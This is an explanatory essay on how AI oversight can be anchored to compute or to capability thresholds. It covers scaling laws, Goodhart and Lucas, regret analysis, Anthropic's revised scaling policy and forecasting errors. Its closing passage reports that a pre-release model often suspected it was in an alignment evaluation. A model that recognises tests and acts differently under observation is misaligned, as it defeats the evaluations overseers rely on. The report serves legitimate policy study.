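# Building AI Oversight on Physical and Economic Constants Instead of Capability Forecasts

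## Two ways to decide when AI oversight applies

AI oversight is the set of duties that governments place on the people and companies that build or run advanced AI systems. These duties are to report what they are building, test it, guard it against theft, and sometimes wait for permission before releasing it. No government can place such duties on everyone who writes software, so a regulator needs a rule for choosing which developers, models or buildings to watch. That rule has to rest on something measurable, called its anchor, such as a test score, a company's revenue, the number of chips in a data centre, or the number of arithmetic steps that went into a model.

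The choice is hard because the regulator wants to watch the models that could do the most damage, but nobody can be sure what a model can do before it exists. Congress already faces this problem. By December 2026, its members had put forward three serious proposals on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a testing regime and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Under any such law, somebody has to decide which models count as advanced, preferably before a developer has finished one.

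*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this the problem of "determination time", the moment when a quantity can first be measured. It explains that a developer can estimate the computing power for a training run while budgeting for it. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and the number of users and any harm done to them are known only after release. A duty that must begin before training therefore cannot depend on these later measurements.

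### How developers make a model, and what they need for it

The models are neural networks, which are huge collections of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers show the model examples instead of writing its knowledge in by hand, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a product already on sale. Most of what follows concerns three processes within those stages.

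Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge. Developers feed it billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and a language model learns by predicting the next word. The process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The usual unit of computing power, or compute, is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model.

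Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens whatever led to a good result. The reward can come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is right. Post-training needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of human labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although machine-generated training data has begun to reduce the labour.

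Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but popular services produce billions of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. Developers can now also get better answers from a model by using more inference compute, as in "reasoning" systems, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier progress had come largely from bigger pretraining runs, but from 2025 onwards a growing share came from post-training and this extra inference compute. That shift makes a rule that counts only training compute harder to defend.

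The physical and economic inputs to AI development are chips, electricity, money, data and researchers. The chips do the arithmetic, and electricity runs and cools them. According to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading type of chip in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a large data centre can cost several billion. Data is what the system is trained on. Researchers contribute the algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the training methods, which determine how much ability a developer gets from a given quantity of the other inputs.

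Pretraining is most sensitive to shortages of chips or data, while data preparation and some kinds of fine-tuning are more sensitive to wages and the rules on hiring workers abroad. A government that controls one input therefore has much more influence over some stages than others.

### Rules about ability and rules about inputs

Some rules apply when a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, a developer might have to guard a model more closely if it scores above a set mark on a test of finding security flaws in software. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted for themselves work this way. Other rules depend on the inputs used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of what the resulting model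 could do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) presents both approaches and treats the legal compute thresholds as a proxy for capability.

The two work the same way mechanically. The California group defined a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Under American banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. The law uses size because it is easy to read off a balance sheet and because the failure of a large bank does more harm, though having large assets is no offence and some large banks are very safe. Input rules for AI rest on the same kind of reasoning.

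A reasonable objection to thresholds based on physical and economic constants is that they may not match the purpose of the law. The California group advised choosing a threshold that does by default, so a law against misuse of dangerous abilities would use tests of those abilities. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a sharper version of this objection to American security policy. It argues that officials worried about what AI might do in the world, but wrote rules about FLOP, cluster size and chip performance largely because they could measure them.

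Whether tests would have served the officials better depends partly on whether their capability threshold was based on a measurement or a forecast. With a measured threshold, the duty begins if an existing model's test score passes the mark. With a forecast threshold, it begins when someone predicts that a model will pass the mark by a certain date or at a certain scale. Suppose a law orders developers to lock down any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. If the law requires a measurement, the lockdown starts after the testers report, and by then a thief may have had weeks to copy the weights. If it uses a forecast, the lockdown can start before training, but a wrong forecast can burden a harmless project or leave a dangerous one unguarded.

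Measurements of a model's capabilities are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because, even with finished models to test, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

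Under an input rule, regulators do not have to name the feared ability in advance. But lawmakers who set a threshold such as 10²⁶ are still predicting that models above it will on the whole be more dangerous than models below it. That prediction is based mainly on scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly, roughly along a power law, as developers add compute, data and weights. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that scaling laws predict training error well but particular skills much less well. A skill can appear quite suddenly, though some researchers attribute part of that suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring.

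In exchange, the input rule lets oversight start earlier. A government can call for an audit before the training run begins, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, and no test score allows that. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, recommend using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. They advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

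### From Hwang to Sastry: the idea of governing inputs

In the 2010s, most writing on the social effects of AI said little about hardware except that there was more of it. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was among the first to ask what hardware meant for policy. He looked at the kinds of chip in use, the countries and companies that made them, and new techniques that let developers substitute compute for data, such as having a system learn by playing against itself. He concluded that hardware and its production are more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor, and harder to move out of the reach of government. He had in mind policy tools such as export controls, industrial policy and technical standards.

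Two years later, Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave policymakers a vocabulary for the inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. As Buchanan put it, "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, a text generator with some 175 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on about 540 gigabytes of writing. Computer scientists had long divided their subject this way, but the division was also useful to officials because it listed the things a policy could act on.

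Buchanan later served in the Biden administration, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and introduced its reporting rule for large training runs a year later. By the end of 2023, the United States was therefore already governing AI partly through compute. According to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a summary of an interview with him in late 2025, a lead in compute had given the country time but not safety.

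Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, GovAI, Cambridge and elsewhere made the fullest statement of the case in a long study published in February 2024. They argued first that compute matters. The amount developers used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years, and the added compute had reliably produced better models. They separately argued that governments can feasibly govern compute, and gave four reasons.

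### Four reasons for choosing compute

Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the other inputs and with the trained model on each of the four properties. The grades below are their judgements from early 2024, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
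| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place. The buildings that hold them can cover several football fields, and they need planning permits, cooling plant and enough power for a town. Satellites can photograph them. The paper limits this claim to buildings. An owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who has found one still does not know whether the chips are training a new model, serving an old one or doing work unrelated to AI.

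Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a thing. A person who wants to use an AI chip must possess it or rent it from whoever does, and one customer's job keeps others off the chip while it runs. But once data or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost without depriving the first owner of it. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

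Compute can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which shows what a company could do. A developer can add up the operations in one training run, which shows how much compute went into one model. Dividing a run's operations by a cluster's speed gives the shortest time the run could take. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running nonstop at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of a cluster's full speed, but the calculation lets an outsider work out from the hardware alone which runs are possible. Talent has no comparable measure, and citation counts are about the best anyone has managed.

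The fourth reason is that the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government that wants to know where the chips go therefore has few companies to ask. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute where several of the authors worked, compared this with nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. In 2022, advanced AI chips also made up less than 1% of high-end chips and around one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them need not affect phones or games consoles.

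All four properties bear only on the second claim, that governments can control compute. Critics have since aimed mostly at the first, that controlling compute brings control over what AI can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Goemans and co-authors (2026) list ways a developer can make gains without improving the base model: using more compute at inference, building better software around the model, or getting access to restricted assets such as biological data. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield had already conceded in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that better algorithms steadily lower the compute any given ability requires, and that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took less than 10²³ FLOP. They made a narrower claim than their title suggests,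 and one that is easier to defend, that the *most* capable models would still come from the few developers with the most compute as long as scaling kept producing gains.

The second claim could also, in principle, stop being true. Strictly, an invariant is a quantity that does not change. The inputs to AI are invariants only in a loose sense, in that they may change more slowly or more visibly than capability does. No law of nature limits the world to one maker of lithography machines or requires a developer to put all its chips in one building. Hwang warned in 2018 that the control hardware gives governments "may not be permanent", because people who depend on scarce chips and worry about losing access to them have a motive to invent methods that need fewer. The same reasoning applies to any input on which oversight is based.

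## What a stable feature must do to carry a rule

A feature's slow change in the past is not enough reason to base a rule on it if people who depend on scarce chips have a motive to invent ways around them. A feature can support a rule only if it passes four tests. It must still identify the models of concern after capability has grown a great deal. It must stay linked to danger, so that models above the threshold are generally riskier than models below it. People outside the company must be able to observe it. And the pattern that made it useful must still hold once regulation gives developers a reason to break it.

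Few features do well on all four tests. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by GovAI researchers, gives a preliminary rating of the measures a regulator might use, and four of its criteria are similar to these tests.

| Measure | Updates needed | Correlation with risk | Outsiders can verify it | Difficulty of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Medium | High | High |
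| Effective compute | Low to medium | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Harm | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a run using methods twice as efficient counts double. It tracks risk more closely than raw compute, and a threshold based on it needs moving less often. But a regulator cannot measure it before development starts, and outsiders find it harder to check than raw compute. Harm has the closest link to risk, but it cannot trigger a duty that has to begin early.

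Training compute has the weakest link to risk of the four, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can weaken it further. Besides using more compute for inference, they can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to get similar capability with much less compute. They can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. A developer can do all of this without hiding a chip or falsifying a report, and still end up with the kind of model the rule was meant to catch. Staying linked to risk under regulation is therefore a harder test for a feature than being difficult to cheat.

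### Lucas and Goodhart on rules that change behaviour

Economists worked out the reasons for this in the 1970s. At the time, forecasters described an economy with an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they put different values of x into the equation and left θ alone. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that θ is not a constant of nature. It summarises what people have decided to do, such as how much to save or when to buy a machine, and those decisions depend on the policies people expect. If λ stands for the government's rule for choosing x, then θ is really θ(λ), and a new rule changes both. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically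 alter the structure of econometric models."

Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit could raise investment by about four and a half times as much as the standard method predicted if firms knew the credit would come and go, because they would hurry to buy while it lasted. He also pointed out that an equation can forecast well for years while the policy stays the same and still be useless for predicting the effects of a different policy. A good forecasting record is therefore no evidence that a relationship will hold once policymakers use it for control.

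Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, came to a similar view from experience. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had followed national income most closely. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark is now easiest to find in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He had meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and without the theory behind Lucas's argument.

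Britain's 1971 banking reform shows the mechanism in detail. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) describes how the Bank of England set out to abolish both the ceilings on bank lending and the cartel through which the big banks fixed their interest rates. Under the cartel, the gap between the rate banks charged borrowers and the rate they paid depositors had stayed constant throughout the period covered by the data, so economists had left it out of their equations. After the reform, banks competed for business by paying more for deposits while keeping loans cheap. The gap was sometimes negative, so a company could make money by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan in another. M3, the broad money measure that officials watched, grew at an annual rate of almost 30% over six months of 1973, far faster than the old equations predicted. M1, a narrower measure, stayed close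 to their predictions. Goodhart had urged the Bank before the reform to concentrate on M1, but M3 was already the official index.

This fits Lucas's argument better than the popular version of Goodhart's law, in which people manipulate a number because someone is judging them by it. The banks were competing for customers and did not care about M3, but a quantity that had been constant under the old rules began to change under the new ones. One of the Bank's own controls, which required banks to lodge extra deposits with the Bank, narrowed the gap further and so added to the growth it was supposed to stop.

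The same can happen with training compute. Write a model's capability as K = F(C, θ), where C is training compute and θ is everything else the developer chooses, including the data, the amount of distillation and the inference compute behind each answer. Most of the evidence linking C to K comes from developers who had no legal reason to keep C low. A threshold gives developers just above it a reason to lower C and compensate by changing θ. To judge whether an anchor will survive, a regulator should therefore ask how much of its link to danger depends on choices that developers can easily change. A company can shift spending from training to inference within months, much faster than it could build its own lithography machine.

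Goodhart also warns that authorities that have set a target want to show they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them claim success. For example, an agency could report that few models crossed its compute threshold without checking whether developers had shifted dangerous models outside the threshold's scope.

### Predict-then-act and robust decision making

A forecast can thus fail because of the policy it was meant to support, which is one reason to look for policies that depend less on forecasts. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call the usual approach "predict-then-act". Analysts list the options, predict the possible outcomes of each, value each outcome and weight it by its probability, then choose the option with the best average. The method works when the probabilities have a solid basis.

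It works badly under deep uncertainty, when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the results. Each party then tends to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. Mengesha (2026) applies this point to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* and expects either gridlock, because nobody agrees on the assumptions, or overconfidence in a plan built on one forecast, which fails when events take another course.

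Lempert and his co-authors propose an alternative, robust decision making, which starts from the options. A computer generates hundreds to millions of plausible futures, and analysts look for an option that performs reasonably well across most of them, even if it is the best in none. They then search for futures in which that option fails, and redesign it. The resulting options are usually adaptive, with a first step to take now and a plan for changing course when new information arrives.

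To compare options, the method uses regret, the gap between how well an option performs in a given future and how well the best available option would have performed there:

Regret(option, future) = best performance in that future − performance of the option in that future.

Suppose a government must choose between an input rule, which applies above a certain amount of training compute, and a capability rule, which applies above a certain test score. It does not know the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The invented scores below rate each rule from 0 to 100 by how much harm it prevents, minus its costs.

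| | Slow algorithmic progress | Fast algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Input rule | Score 90, regret 0 | Score 30, regret 25 |
| Capability rule | Score 70, regret 20 | Score 55, regret 0 |

If progress is slow, dangerous models still need very large training runs, so the input rule covers them before training begins. The capability rule scores lower because it applies only after testing. If progress is fast, developers can train dangerous models below the compute threshold, and the input rule misses many of them. The capability rule still covers those that someone tests.

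A predict-then-act analysis needs a probability p for slow progress. The input rule has the better average if 90p + 30(1 − p) is greater than 70p + 55(1 − p), or when p is above 5/9 (about 56%). Two officials who put p at 50% and 60% would therefore support different laws, and no evidence available in 2026 could settle such a small disagreement.

Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret does not require p. Here it favours the capability rule, whose worst regret is 20, compared with 25 for the alternative. But if the capability rule scored 60 instead of 70 under slow progress, its worst regret would be 30 and the criterion would favour the alternative. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion can also give too much weight to an unlikely disaster, that it ignores how many people hold a view, and that participants can manipulate it by lying about how seriously they take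 each future. They therefore use regret mainly to find where an option fails.

In this example, the input rule fails because its threshold stays fixed while methods improve. Suppose a regulator could revise the threshold every year. Suppose also that this version scored 85 under slow progress, because revisions cost money and make the law less predictable, and 50 under fast progress. Its regret would be only 5 in either case, and it would have the best average of the three for any p between 25% and 80%. The numbers are made up, and real revisions might come too late or not at all, but an adaptive rule of this kind lets officials act even when they disagree widely about the future.

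### The forecast hidden in an input rule

The main objection to input rules is that they still depend on forecasts. Choosing 10²⁶ FLOP requires predicting how much capability that amount of compute will produce, and so does each later revision. Critics can at least challenge a capability forecast, because it specifies which ability is expected and when. When the same guess is expressed as a number of FLOP, it looks like a physical fact, and people may stop asking where it came from.

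*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) shows how hard it is to avoid relying on capability measurements. It proposes compute thresholds as the trigger for pausing AI development, and rejects tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because they can miss unknown ways for a model to fail. It also warns that new methods would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, and suggests that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests to choose the next one. The threshold would therefore still depend on capability measurements, though only at each revision and not for every model.

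Supporters of input rules can reply that the exchange rate between compute and capability is easier to track than capability itself. Forecasting capability means predicting which new skills will appear and when, while tracking the exchange rate only requires measuring how much less compute it now takes to match an earlier model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one method, which puts models on a common scale of estimated capability, picks a level that some model has already reached, and looks for later models that reached it with less training compute. If at least three models qualify, it fits a line through them, and the slope gives the rate at which the compute requirement is falling. A regulator could repeat this every year and correct the threshold before an error grew very large.

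A critic might find this reply only partly convincing, because the method measures general capability and a dangerous skill may get cheaper at a different rate.

It also requires knowing how much compute went into each model, which developers do not always disclose. Published estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from threefold to sixtyfold, so the rate is not well known. The reply explains how to update a threshold better than it explains where to set it initially, since someone must still decide what level of capability is dangerous. A capability rule requires the same decision, because a regulator cannot use a test score until someone has judged which scores are dangerous. An input rule also requires a forecast of how much compute it takes to reach that level of capability.

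### How long an input rule lasts

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers compute thresholds as part of an international halt and sets out two conditions for such a threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions harder to meet. If a dangerous model comes to need less compute than the threshold, the government can lower the threshold. But lowering it does not help if someone can train the model on unmonitored chips.

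Let R be the compute needed today to train a dangerous model, and suppose that it falls by a factor a each year. Let U be the largest amount of compute that anyone can put into a training run without being monitored, and suppose that it grows by a factor h each year. After t years, the dangerous model needs R/aᵗ and the largest unmonitored budget is U × hᵗ. The rule holds until the two are equal, at a time T when R/U = (a × h)ᵀ. Taking logarithms gives

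T = ln(R/U) / (ln a + ln h).

Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the largest unmonitored budget, and this budget grows by half each year, so that R/U = 100 and h = 1.5. The rule then lasts about 3.1 years if a = 3, 1.7 years if a = 10, and 1.0 year if a = 60. The table compares these results with those from two ways of making the rule last longer. All values are illustrative.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | R/U = 100, h = 1.5 | Unmonitored budget frozen (R/U = 100, h = 1) | Tenfold larger margin (R/U = 1,000, h = 1.5) |
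|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 | 1.0 year | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Freezing the unmonitored budget adds more than a year when a is 3, but only about a month when a is 60. If methods improve fast enough, even perfect control over new chips adds very little time. A government can also widen the margin by monitoring smaller clusters, though it would then have to inspect many more owners, and this benefit also shrinks as a rises.

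The formula also partly addresses the hidden-forecast objection. It uses the logarithm of R, so when a is 3, an official who overestimates R tenfold expects the rule to last only about a year and a half longer than it will. Assuming a is 3 when it is actually 60 is worse, because the rule then lasts a third as long as expected. A regulator therefore needs to notice quickly if the exchange rate has begun to move faster, but does not need a precise forecast of what a dangerous model will require.

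These results assume that both rates stay constant and that required compute falls as fast for the dangerous ability as for capability in general. They also assume that whoever trains in secret has methods as good as those of the leading developers. If the best methods stay secret, the calculated T is too short. A further assumption is that danger depends on training compute alone, but distillation and extra inference could end the rule's usefulness sooner. Finally, U must include everything that someone could combine without being noticed. Barnett warns that developers may learn to spread a training run over many small clusters, each of them permitted. If ten such clusters could work together as well as one large one, U would rise tenfold and T would fall by half, from 3.1 to 1.5 years when a is 3.

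The formula also assumes that the rule doesn't affect a or h, which is the kind of assumption Lucas criticised. A limit on compute might slow algorithmic progress because, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. If the limit reduced a from 3 to 2, the rule in the example would last 4.2 years instead of 3.1. But scarcity could also raise a, for the reason Hwang gave, and so could automation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may take over relatively early, and that a better training method can go straight into the next training run.

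## Capability thresholds and the record of capability forecasts

If better methods can make a compute threshold obsolete within a year or two, a regulator might prefer to base the rule on capability. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous however little compute it took to train, and a capability threshold would cover it. The leading AI companies have based their safety policies on capability thresholds since 2023, so there is some record of how well this approach works.

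### From a named danger to a pass mark

A developer first has to describe the ability it fears. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI research, and in February 2026 it referred to an ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April the company settled on the first meaning, according to the version history on Anthropic's (2026) *Responsible Scaling Policy* page. In May, version 3.3 also changed the weapons threshold to match the feared threat more closely.

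The developer then chooses tests. The quickest are sets of questions that a model can answer in minutes. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more realistic kind called a threat simulation. Novices carry out a harmless imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. If 10% succeed alone and 35% succeed with help, the model has added 25 percentage points, and someone still has to decide whether that increase is too large.

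That decision sets the pass mark, which should be somewhat below the level of real danger because models keep improving between rounds of tests. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Setting a threshold by measurement therefore still requires a forecast, though over months rather than years.

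Safeguards have to be ready before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's plan for its third safety level, ASL-3, combined limits on who could use a model, automatic filters on questions and answers, slower checks for misuse afterwards, and stricter control over access to the weights. The last step is to act on the result, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models.

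OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a similar sequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to give the company time to respond before a model reaches one.

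### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*. It had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. The company had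 applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly persuade rivals or governments to act on evidence that had not settled the question internally.

Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness, and that the highest safety levels required measures that no company could take alone. A RAND report had described the strictest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that it could meet them easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

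The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts review these reports in some circumstances. In April, the company made explicit that it remains free to pause, but no test result requires it to do so.

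In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he had always seen the original policy as a first attempt, to be revised as its design flaws showed, and that its text had always let the company change key commitments if competitors made no similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast". In the discussion under the post, he added that there was far less political will to slow AI for safety than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for the policy now looked untenable. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. Another participant objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

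The competitive pressure has little to do with using capability as an anchor. A company that promised on its own to stop at 10²⁷ FLOP would face the same rivals and the same temptation to revise its promise. The ambiguity does come from the capability anchor, because whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can depend on how someone interprets a laboratory trial, while a developer can simply add up the FLOP in a training run. This ambiguity also gives the company a way out, since it would bear the cost of a pause and also decides whether the evidence requires one.

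Anthropic had met the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research. Two weeks before the new policy, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. So it decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This trigger is simpler to apply because comparing two models is easier than deciding whether either has reached an absolute level of danger.

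### How far off the forecasts were

Another problem with basing thresholds on forecasts is that forecasters have often been wrong. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records and AI specialists how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The forecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One question cannot show whether a group is badly calibrated, but a government that had relied on either estimate would have been unprepared.

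At least one forecast has been too high rather than too low. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted a model's general rating from its release date, and then its score on particular tests from that rating. It forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the start of 2026. The best published score then was about 81%, so the forecast was about six points too high, a small error for a prediction made almost a year ahead.

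Forecasters do worse when the trend itself changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before. The change came around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Epoch AI also cites a 40% acceleration, from October 2024, in the time horizon that the testing nonprofit METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts. A third break came in early 2026, in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the change at a factor of 7.1.

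The last column below shows the fraction of the later progress that a forecaster would have predicted by extending the old trend. It equals one divided by the speed-up.

| Measure | Break in trend | Speed-up | Share of later progress predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times | 53% |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times | 71% |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times | 14% |

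These are extrapolations, and a good forecaster might have done better, but a legislature would probably use this kind of projection to set a date in a law. Even the smallest of the three errors compounds quickly. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, a 40% speed-up would shorten the doubling time to five months. Over two years, the horizon would then grow about 28-fold instead of 11-fold.

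Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, rose too quickly for annual reviews to track. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A regulator who checked once a year could have found no ability worth regulating at one review and a 50% threshold already well passed at the next. Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the software around it. If the threshold were 80%, the same model would fall short on the standard setup and pass on the adapted one. For this reason, Apollo had made separate forecasts for agents with basic software and agents with carefully optimised software.

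Some bold forecasts have not yet been resolved. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, though it also expects AI to speed up research engineering inside AI companies about twofold by early 2027. The recent record gives some reason to prepare for progress faster than the trend, but it is too short to show how much faster.

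### When a model suspects a test

A rule based on measurement avoids most of this if the measurements are good, but testers are finding good measurements harder to get. A benchmark can show a limit to a model's ability only if the model fails part of it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays below some bound, and that fewer tests can now show this. METR's researchers reached a similar conclusion in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research have also become harder to measure.

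A harder problem arises when the model can recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, such as whether it breaks a rule to finish a task.

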